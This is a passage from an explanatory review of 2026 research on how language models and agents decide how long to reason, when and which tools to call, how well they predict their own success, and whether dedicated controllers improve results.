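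About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have been able to use those methods, because a method it uses 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a theory in which training only changes how often a model uses methods it already has.

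In their theory, a model carries over preferences to a new problem from training problems it treats as similar. Suppose the model uses methods A and B equally often on the new problem before training, and training on a single other problem raises its use of A on that problem from 50% to 90%. If the similarity between the two problems is 1, its use of A on the new problem also rises to 90%. If the similarity is 0.5, it rises to 75%. These increases happen whether or not A works on the new problem. If the methods that training favours all fail on the new problem, the model gets worse at it.

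Their measurements were mixed, as the theory allows. Training on mathematics improved the mathematics scores of both a Qwen and a Gemma model, but on many other tasks the same training data raised one model's score and lowered the other's. They also measured how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, which shows whether it still has a method that works, even if it rarely uses it. In mathematics, the trained model usually did better on a single attempt and worse over 1,024, probably because training had suppressed some methods that rare problems needed. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

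Models also make some sensible choices without special training in long reasoning. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) gave models puzzles that asked which pair of variables produced a set of results. With fewer than about four variables, most models checked every pair. As the number of variables grew, and the number of pairs grew faster (four variables make 6 pairs, ten make 45), they switched to going through the results one by one and eliminating candidates. Both reasoning models and ordinary instruction-following models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families switched without being prompted. The pattern was different for the logical functions XOR and XNOR, where a single result rules out fewer candidates, so the models were responding to more than the size of the puzzle.

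### Reasoning for too long, or giving up too soon

Models have been less successful at deciding how much effort to use. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes reasoning models that write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for very little gain. It also reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning up to a point and then falls.

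*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured overthinking in six open models. It collected 16 attempts at each question, stopped each attempt at regular intervals, and sampled 16 answers from each stopping point. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the reasoning was redundant by this measure, and overthinking lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

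More redundant reasoning didn't mean a larger loss. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, 78.8% of the reasoning was redundant but the loss was only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% was redundant and the loss was 16.98 points. Extra reasoning on an easy sum mostly wastes computing time, but on a hard science question it may lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

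*DyCon* (2026) found that the right answer typically first appears in the first third to half of the reasoning. The rest is not all waste, because the model doesn't know at that point that the answer is right. In the earlier example of a draft answer that was right 60% of the time, checking it raised the expected score by 0.094 after subtracting the penalty for checking, even though most checks would only have confirmed a right answer and so would look redundant in hindsight. The lost accuracy is better evidence of a bad decision.

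Some models have the opposite fault and abandon promising lines of reasoning too early, which Wang and colleagues called underthinking in a 2025 study. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises their findings. Wrong answers on hard benchmarks, including a 2024 American mathematics competition, used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. But harder problems probably cause both wrong answers and more switching, so the figures don't show how many more answers the models would have got right by switching less.

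Agents that use tools can reason too much or too little. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested an agent on mathematics problems and on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. When the agent reasoned too much, it took longer, called more tools and ran out of tokens more often, without doing correspondingly better. When it reasoned too little, its answers tended to be wrong or incomplete. The more common fault differed between the two benchmarks, so making the agent always reason more, or always reason less, would not have fixed both.

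An ordinary outcome reward does little to correct either fault, because it ignores length and gives zero to every failed attempt, including one that abandoned a good idea.

### Teaching a model how much effort to spend

One remedy is to charge for length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* does this by making the reward for a right answer shrink with each token. A fixed charge per token works in much the same way and is easier to calculate. Suppose a quick attempt takes 1,000 tokens and a long one takes 20,000. On an easy problem they succeed 95% and 96% of the time, and on a hard problem 20% and 70%. The average reward after the charge is:

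| | Quick attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, charge of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Hard problem, charge of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Easy problem, charge of 0.04 per 1,000 tokens | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Hard problem, charge of 0.04 per 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | −0.10 |

With the lower penalty, the reward favours quick answers to easy problems and long reasoning on hard ones, while the higher penalty makes it favour quick answers to both. In effect, the model learns an estimate of the value of computation during training, so it doesn't have to work it out for each problem.

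A developer could use the same idea to build the effort settings in current products, by putting the effort level in the prompt during training and penalising each token less at higher levels. The level would then be another feature of the problem that the model could recognise, so it would learn to reason briefly at "low" and at length at "high", while still adjusting to the difficulty of each request.

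Penalizing length teaches a model to vary its effort only if it can tell easy problems from hard ones. Otherwise it will learn one habit for both, as in the two-method example, and too high a penalty will make it give up on hard problems. Difficulty may also become clear only after the model has started. *DyCon* argues that no single stopping threshold can work for all problems, and proposes a controller that updates its estimate of difficulty as the reasoning goes on. Such stopping rules don't show how well current models set their own effort. The six open models in the October 2026 measurements all date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

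### Choosing methods for open problems

The most impressive evidence that models can pick methods without help comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 well-known problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that the successes took about three hours of computing on average. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if a problem was "open". OpenAI said a single agent wrote nearly every paper, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

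The model used different methods on different problems, and at least some of its choices were good. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the model's proof of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970 but were stuck on fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by the kind of formula they needed. The model's proof avoids that step. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says the model used a favourite technique of his, which replaces one geometric object with another, on two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. A system that chose techniques only by a problem's topic would be unlikely to use the same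 one on both.

The model also decided whether to try to prove or disprove a conjecture. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%). Most of the results are general proofs, so the model didn't succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples.

However, the share of counterexamples depends on which conjectures are false as well as on how a system works. Suppose one system spends an hour trying to prove each false conjecture before looking for a counterexample, and another starts looking immediately. If both eventually find the counterexamples, they have the same share, although the second made the better choice.

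The successes alone also can't show how well the model chooses methods. It made progress on about 9% of the problems, which could happen if it picked the right method for each problem or if it tried the same few methods on all 4,000 and succeeded wherever one happened to fit. The failures would help distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed on, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Finished papers also leave out the approaches that the model tried and dropped. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Mowshowitz reads these accounts as showing that the model spends much of its effort on checking, which is some evidence about how it divides its time.

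People still chose the approach in some of the largest results. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on how he and Claude worked on the November 2026 proof. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then took the lead, including on a crucial decision about how many times to repeat one of the proof's main constructions.

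## Do agents know when to use a tool, and which one?

AI agents are fairly good at picking the right tool from a short list, but worse at judging whether they need a tool at all. They often search the web or run code for questions they could answer without them, and skip the tool on questions they then get wrong. Training has sharply reduced needless tool calls in some systems without lowering accuracy. The main remaining weakness is that models are poor at estimating their own chances of success.

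A tool is any program an agent can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The agent has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, and when to stop and answer.

### Needless calls and missing calls

Overuse means calling a tool when the model would have done just as well without it. Underuse means answering without a tool when one would have helped. Both depend on the model as well as the question, since a strong model may reliably do a sum without the calculator that a weaker one needs.

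In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as necessary for a model if the model made at least one mistake in ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the problems and failed to call it when necessary on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B erred the other way, making needless calls on 15.0% and missing necessary ones on 39.0%. On factual questions, with a search tool, Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often than it made needless ones. Telling every model to use tools less would therefore help in some cases and harm in others.

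Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal states. On arithmetic, these classifiers could often predict whether a model needed the calculator. In most of the bad decisions, the internal state indicated the right choice but the model made the other one. That doesn't prove the models "knew" what to do, because a classifier can pick up signs of difficulty that the model itself doesn't use.

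In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these decisions affect the quality of answers. They asked models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, first without web search, then with a required search, and then with the choice left to the model. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The percentages in the table show how often each model searched when it had the choice.

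| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as it should have but gained nothing, so it must often have searched on the wrong questions. The hindsight column overstates what a perfect decision-maker could achieve, because it takes the higher of two scores for each question and some of the difference between them is luck. Still, searching made GPT-OSS-120B's answer worse in 32% of the cases where it could already answer well, and improved it in 44% of the cases where it couldn't.

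In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring tool overuse as the share of questions a model can answer correctly without tools on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can solve 80 of 100 problems alone and uses a calculator on 20 of those 80, its overuse rate is 25%. Underuse doesn't affect the rate, so a model that never called a tool would have a perfect score.

SMART-ER, a training set designed to reduce tool overuse, contains worked solutions that mix steps that need a tool with steps that don't. Each step comes with a written reason for using a tool or not. Models trained to imitate these solutions made 24% fewer tool calls and performed 37% better. Overuse roughly halved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but barely changed for the Llama model on the harder MATH problems. The approach also relies on someone first deciding which steps in the training solutions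 need which tools.

### Charging for each call

Reinforcement learning could teach the same thing without those labels. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't depend on the number of calls or the length of reasoning, and the obvious remedy is again a fixed penalty. If each call carries a penalty of λ, the reward is accuracy minus λ times the number of calls. An agent that maximizes this reward would make a call only if it raised the chance of success by more than λ.

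Suppose that a search raises the chance of success from 95% to 97% on an easy question and from 40% to 80% on a hard one. Some hard questions need one search to get that gain, and others need three. The table gives the gain in average reward from using the tool:

| Charge per call (λ) | Easy question, one call | Hard question, one call | Hard question, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.39 | +0.37 |
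| 0.05 | −0.03 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 0.15 | −0.13 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

With a penalty of 0.05, the model makes the right decision every time. With a penalty of 0.01, it still searches on easy questions, and with a penalty of 0.15, it doesn't search on hard questions that need three calls. In this example, any penalty between 0.02 and about 0.13 would work.

Training a model with that reward is harder. Suppose the model attempts the easy question 16 times and searches in eight of those attempts. With λ at 0.05, searching lowers the average reward by 0.03. But the success rates of two groups of eight attempts differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, more than three times the effect the model should learn from. The model would need about 680 attempts at questions like this for the effect to be twice the standard deviation. Raising λ to 0.15 makes the effect easier to detect, but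 then the model learns not to search when it needs three calls. A large penalty can also discourage a model that is still learning to search well. If early searches raise its success on hard questions by only 4 percentage points, even a penalty of 0.05 will teach it to stop searching before it improves.

The usual training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, adds another complication. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a penalty of 0.05 for a tool call lowers an attempt's score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, while a wrong answer lowers it by two. If every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out λ. A penalty of 0.001 then pushes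 the model as hard as a penalty of 0.15. The strength of the push therefore depends largely on how often the model succeeds, not just on the λ the designer chose.

### Scoring accuracy and tool use separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, similarly argue against a single combined reward and propose keeping two scores separate. Their agent, Metis, answers questions about images and can run Python code or search for text or images.

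The first score covers accuracy, and the training method compares it across all 16 attempts at a question in the usual way. The second covers efficiency. A right answer gets 1 / (T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls, so it scores 1 with no calls and 0.5 with one. The method compares efficiency only among the right answers, and ignores it if fewer than two attempts are right. It then adds the two results, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

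Suppose ten of the 16 attempts are right, six without a tool and four with one call. The average efficiency score is 0.8, so training favours the six over the four. Now suppose the question is hard and all ten right answers used one call. They all score 0.5, so the efficiency part has no effect and the model isn't penalised for the necessary call. A wrong answer never earns credit for using fewer calls. Early in training, when few attempts succeed, the model mostly learns to get answers right. The pressure to save calls grows as it improves.

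The method can still reward lucky guesses too much. If nine right answers each used one tool call and the tenth was a guess with no call, the guess scores three standard deviations above the average for efficiency. The accuracy score counteracts this by penalising wrong guesses, provided the efficiency weight is small enough.

Yan and colleagues report tool use of 98% with ordinary GRPO and 2% with Metis. In one place they call this a fall in tool invocations and in another a fall in redundant ones, and they never define "redundant", so it is safer to read the figures as overall tool use. Accuracy rose at the same time:

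| Training | V* Bench (fine visual detail) | CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | MathVista (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 86.4% | 46.3% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.7% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| Efficiency weight 0.10 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| Efficiency weight 0.15 (Metis) | 91.1% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| Efficiency weight 0.20 | 87.4% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

The comparison with GRPO is fair in that both versions used the same model and data. Yan and colleagues had already removed training examples that the base model could solve every time without tools, so careful data selection was apparently not enough for ordinary GRPO to teach the model to avoid unnecessary tool calls. But someone still has to find the right weight. At 0.20, Metis did worse than at 0.15 on all five benchmarks in this test, and worse than ordinary GRPO on V* Bench.

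The reason accuracy rose is less clear. Yan and colleagues say that needless calls add noise that misleads the model, which fits what Wu and colleagues found with web search. Yan and colleagues also credit Python for a 26-point gain over the base model on WeMath, another set of visual mathematics problems. Python could hardly explain a gain that large if Metis used tools on only 2% of those questions, so either Metis used them more often there or the gain came mostly from better reasoning.

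### Choosing from hundreds of tools

Metis has only three tools, but a company's agent may have hundreds or thousands. The simplest design puts every tool's description in the prompt, but accuracy falls as the list grows. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw every tool picked the right one 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. With 752 or more tools from a set of Alibaba's cloud tools, the descriptions no longer fit in the model's context window. A system that first retrieved the 15 most relevant tools still chose correctly 81.6% of the time with 3,616 tools.

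If retrieval gives the model too short a shortlist of tools, the right one may be missing, and if the shortlist is too long, the model may choose badly. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to choose the length for each request. It reads down a ranked list of tools and decides after each one whether to stop. When the shortlist contains the right tool, the program gets a larger reward for a shorter list, based on how unlikely a random list of that length would be to contain the tool. With 500 tools in total, the reward is about 7 points for a list of 3 and about 2 for a list of 100.

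On a set of 370 tools, the program showed about 7 tools on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the program's lists and 87.1% of the time from fixed lists of five. The program did less well on another benchmark, ToolBench, where it included the right tool 61.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a fixed list of five. However, it sometimes found tools ranked sixth or lower, which a list of five always misses.

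The strongest models sometimes do better with a full list of tools than a short one. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models did better when shown 5 of 128 tools instead of all of them, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

Tool collections also change, so an agent may have to choose a tool that didn't exist when it was trained. *AutoTool* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning each tool's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. At each choice, the model explains what kind of tool it needs and why, then produces an embedding of its own, and the system favours the tools whose embeddings are closest to it. Adding a tool only requires a description, and the model doesn't need to have memorised the tool's name.

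Training has two phases. In the first, the model imitates worked solutions and then goes through reinforcement learning, so that it can reason, choose tools and use their results coherently. The second phase trains only the steps where the model chooses a tool. The model attempts each question eight times. A second model scores the reasoning behind each choice, and the method adds a score for whether the final answer was right. The method then ranks the attempts by these scores and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The model therefore learns which tool to use partly from whether its final answers were right and partly from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasons in the worked solutions.

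With Qwen3-8B, *AutoTool* scored 4.2 points higher than GRPO on average across nine benchmarks, but only 1.2 points higher than ARPO, a stronger training method for agents. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, it beat ARPO by one question.

The model's results with new tools are better evidence for the design. Zou and colleagues collected 1,346 tools and used only 460 of them in training. When the model could use only the other 886, its accuracy fell by less than 2% on a mathematics benchmark and a search benchmark. But all 1,346 were code, search or image tools. An unfamiliar search engine works much like a familiar one, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of tool.

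Zou and colleagues also compared *AutoTool*, which had to choose its own tools, with a version that received the right tool at every step. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *AutoTool* scored at most 2 points lower on five benchmarks. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 33.2%, compared with 35.2% for the version given the right tool. Most of its mistakes on these tasks must therefore have come from something other than choosing the wrong tool.

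### Stopping too late and too early

An agent can pick a sensible tool and then use it for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents whose source kept returning nothing useful. The agents correctly judged the results useless but, as with the calculator, didn't act on their judgments. They kept querying the source even when they could see a running count of those judgments.

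Other agents stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation written by agents, cites an earlier study, SeekBench, in which search agents answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers hadn't taught those agents to wait. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

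### Can a model predict its own success?

To follow the λ rule, an agent has to estimate its chance of success with and without the tool. Suppose the true chances are 90% with a search and 50% without, but the model estimates 92% and 88%. With λ at 0.05, the estimated gain of 4 points is too small to justify searching. The model follows the rule correctly and doesn't search, but because its estimates are wrong, it misses a 0.35 increase in average reward.

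*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but turned out badly because the estimates were too high. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on. Agents can also be overconfident about finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that reviewed their completed work predicted a 77% success rate, when the real rate was 22%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs tended to make the estimates more accurate, but they were still too high.

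Models don't seem to have special insight into their own behaviour either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models records of their behaviour in earlier tests and asked them to predict how they would behave in others. Their predictions correlated only weakly with their actual behaviour (0.19). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better predictions from the same records (0.28).

Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether it could answer a question without a tool. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the model's own report. When tool calls were limited, giving them to the questions with the greatest predicted need improved average results for all six open models tested. The researchers had less success predicting whether a call would help, which also depends on what the tool returns.

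Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The reward for a stated confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, saying 30% earns 0.79 on average and saying 90% earns 0.43.

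In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, it could recognise many of the tasks it was going to fail, which would help it decide when to ask a person for help. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which an agent must do to know when to switch tools.

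## Does it help to give one part of the system the sole job of deciding what to do next?

A separate controller often improves an AI system's results, usually by a few percentage points, but it uses part of the budget. On some tasks, a single strong agent that keeps working does just as well. A controller may help because agents using tools have judged a source useless and then queried it again anyway. A part of the system that only makes such judgments and acts on them may do so more reliably.

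### A controller that shortens reasoning

*MetaCtrl* (September 2026) applies this idea within a single stretch of reasoning. A controller with about 4 billion parameters steers a second model, the reasoner, whose weights stay fixed. The reasoner writes its first step on its own. After that it pauses whenever a paragraph ends in a full stop or a question mark, and the controller reads the problem and the latest reasoning and picks one of four actions:

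| Action | What the system adds to the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing |
| Fast think | A sentence about keeping only the essential derivation and avoiding repetition |
| Skip think | A sentence about solving the problem directly with as little reasoning as possible |
| Stop think | A sentence declaring the reasoning sufficient and asking for the conclusion |

The reasoner then continues from the added sentence as if it were its own. In one test problem, six witches each shake hands with ten sorcerers, and the reasoner must count the handshakes. Without the controller, the reasoner soon reached 60, then counted again by other methods and tried smaller numbers, using 2,479 tokens. With the controller, which chose "continue", "skip think" and "stop think" in turn, the reasoner gave the same answer in 409 tokens.

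The designers trained the controller on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a group of eight attempts at each. A wrong answer scores −1. A right answer scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short compared with the other right answers in the group. If three right answers took 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, they would score 1.5, 1.375 and 1. A short wrong answer gets no bonus, so the bonus doesn't encourage the controller to cut a hard problem short. The method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids one of the distortions that affect penalties for tool calls. The bonus has a similar flaw, though, because the shortest right answer scores 0.5 more than the longest even when all the right answers are nearly the same length.

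The controller improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning when paired with the reasoner used in its training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The token counts include the controller's own output.

| Benchmark | Reasoner alone | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2%, 2,857 tokens | 88.0%, 1,644 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 10,570 tokens | 56.7%, 5,899 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8%, 5,349 tokens | 42.4%, 2,234 tokens |
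| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 38.4%, 10,516 tokens | 42.3%, 2,932 tokens |

The same controller worked with reasoners that weren't used in its training. It raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut the length by 53.7%. With a larger DeepSeek model, accuracy stayed about the same and the length fell by 45.6%. When the controller shared one graphics processor with Qwen3-8B, the average time for a GPQA question fell from 81 seconds to 22.

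Training the controller mattered more than its general ability. The designers also tried five leading models as controllers, with instructions but no training. On MATH-500, all five made the reasoner less accurate than it was alone, and GPT-5.6-Luna lowered its score from 85.2% to 76.4%. Several often hurried the reasoner on hard problems. Before training, the small controller did this too, choosing "fast think" 86.9% of the time on the hardest MATH-500 problems and "continue" only 0.6%. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2% of the time, so much of what it learned was when not to intervene.

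The gains depend on the details of the design. The designers compared five reward settings, and only the one they kept beat the uncontrolled reasoner on all five benchmarks in that test. Raising the basic reward for a right answer from 1 to 1.5 lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 40.7%. They made these comparisons on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which may make the setting they kept look better than it is. Adding a fifth action, which asked the reasoner to check its work, lowered accuracy on every benchmark.

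*MetaCtrl* is good evidence that a controller can learn from outcomes how much effort to spend and when to stop. It doesn't test whether a controller can learn to choose a technique, because none of the four actions is an instruction to try a different method.

### A controller that directs other agents

The Meta-Reasoning Agent, which Dahal and colleagues at Meta also presented in September 2026, has a controller that manages more than the length of the reasoning. It can send a worker to try a new approach, check a result or repair an earlier attempt. Each worker is a single model call or, on programming tasks, a coding agent. The system stores every worker's output in memory under an identifier and a title. The controller is given the titles and can open any entry, but between cycles it keeps only a short written summary of the run.

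Suppose that three workers have each tried to prove a theorem about every whole number n, and one of them used induction. A proof by induction shows that the claim holds for n = 1 and that each case implies the next, but this worker never proved the case n = 1. The controller now goes through four stages, each with its own instructions:

1. In Assess, the controller reads the new outputs and gives each a verdict of likely correct, has gaps or fundamentally flawed. It marks the induction proof as having gaps, stores a note that the case n = 1 is missing, and updates its account of the run.
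2. In Propose, it lists possible next steps, such as repairing the induction proof, asking another worker to check it, looking for a counterexample to a claim it relies on, or starting again. It doesn't yet know how much of the budget is left, so it can list expensive options.
3. In Evaluate, it learns what remains of the budget, rates each option as high, medium or low value, and decides to assign one worker to the repair. This is a rough judgment of the value of computation, in words instead of numbers.
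4. In Dispatch, it writes the worker's instructions and attaches the induction proof and the note about n = 1. The worker sees none of the controller's other reasoning.

The worker returns a repaired proof, and the next cycle begins. The controller's instructions tell it to stop only if it would stake the whole run on one answer being right. It can't write its own answer, so it has to submit one already in memory.

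The staged controller makes at least four calls per cycle before any worker starts. The baseline, the Direct Control Agent, uses the same model and workers but chooses each action in one call, using the full history of the run. Suppose each cycle uses three workers and the budget is 25 calls. The staged controller can run three cycles, with nine worker calls, and has four calls left to assess the results and submit. The direct controller can run six cycles, with 18 worker calls, and has one call left. The staged controller therefore has to choose its worker calls well enough to make up for having half as many.

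### Results with large and small budgets

Dahal and colleagues compared the two controllers on four benchmarks. IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 olympiad-style proofs, and ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. LongCoT-mini has 507 problems with long chains of steps. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The main tests allowed 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench. In each cell, the first score is for direct control and the second for the Meta-Reasoning Agent:

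| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, and its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Some of the gains are tiny, such as GPT-5.5's 0.4 points on LongCoT-mini, which is about two problems. The consistency is better evidence than any single gain. If the two controllers were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one of them would win all 12 about once in 2,000 times. But the comparisons share models and benchmarks, so a sweep by chance is more likely than that.

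On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0%, 13.5 points below the Meta-Reasoning Agent. Direct control closed 5.7 points of that gap, so the staged controller accounts for at most 7.8 points. The two controllers had the same call allowance, but the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of it and the direct controller used only about 18%, so the extra points took about five times as many calls.

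Making more calls doesn't guarantee a better result, however. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls on ProgramBench, from 376 to 768, as its allowance tripled from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. It scored highest at the middle allowance.

The staged controller can do worse than direct control at small budgets. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% under the Meta-Reasoning Agent and 62.7% under direct control. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse under the agent at 400 calls, but its score there rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget grew to 1,200 calls, while its score under direct control stayed near 64%. The advantage in the table therefore applies to the largest budgets that Dahal and colleagues tested.

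### Finding a right answer and recognising it

An agent can fail because no worker found a right answer, or because one did and the controller submitted a wrong one. Dahal and colleagues define coverage as the share of runs that contain a right answer, and selection as the share of those runs in which the agent submits one. The success rate is coverage multiplied by selection, so an agent with 80% coverage and 90% selection succeeds 72% of the time. Trying more approaches can raise coverage but also leave more wrong answers to choose from. If coverage rose to 90% and selection fell to 80%, the success rate would not change.

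The Meta-Reasoning Agent improved coverage in most settings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, coverage was 20 points higher than under direct control on the olympiad proofs and 10 points higher on LongCoT-mini. This may be partly because the agent builds more on earlier work. On the proofs, it produced about twice as many worker outputs as direct control and passed earlier outputs to later workers about ten times as often.

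Dahal and colleagues measured how well the system recognises right answers by calculating how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the olympiad proofs, the workers' confidence in their own answers scored 0.55, and the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. A worker can only rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If it rates nearly everything high, most pairs tie and the score stays near 0.5, however good the proofs are.

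The controller's advantage was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. The measure also seems to pool answers from different problems, so a judge can score well partly by telling easy problems from hard ones. That wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same problem, as the controller must at the end of a run. The small agent that learned to state its confidence in household tasks was much better at telling easy tasks from hard ones than at choosing between attempts at the same task.

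The evidence on the final choice is mixed. Dahal and colleagues compared each submission with a random pick from the candidates at the end of the run's longest chain of work. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent beat the random pick by 11 points, and direct control beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini, the two controllers were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control on that benchmark's chess problems. Based on a sample of those runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that extra checking led the agent to abandon correct answers.

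### What the controller knows

Unlike direct control, the Meta-Reasoning Agent decides in stages, keeps a short account instead of the full history, and can look things up in memory. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences. The short account alone could explain much of the gain. In the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, direct control's history grew past a million characters, and models have trouble finding information in texts that long.

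The controller also did no learning. Its decisions come from the underlying model and from instructions that people wrote, including rules about when to use a method. On ProgramBench, these rules allow only one worker at a time to edit the code, because parallel workers overwrite each other's files. They also require each feature to be tested by a worker other than the one that wrote it before the controller stops.

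The memory covers only the current problem, so after 20 proofs the controller would have no more information than at the start about which theorems suit induction. The study therefore supports deliberately allocating work within a long problem, but it doesn't show that a controller can learn which method fits which type of problem.

### Orchestrators that learn from many problems

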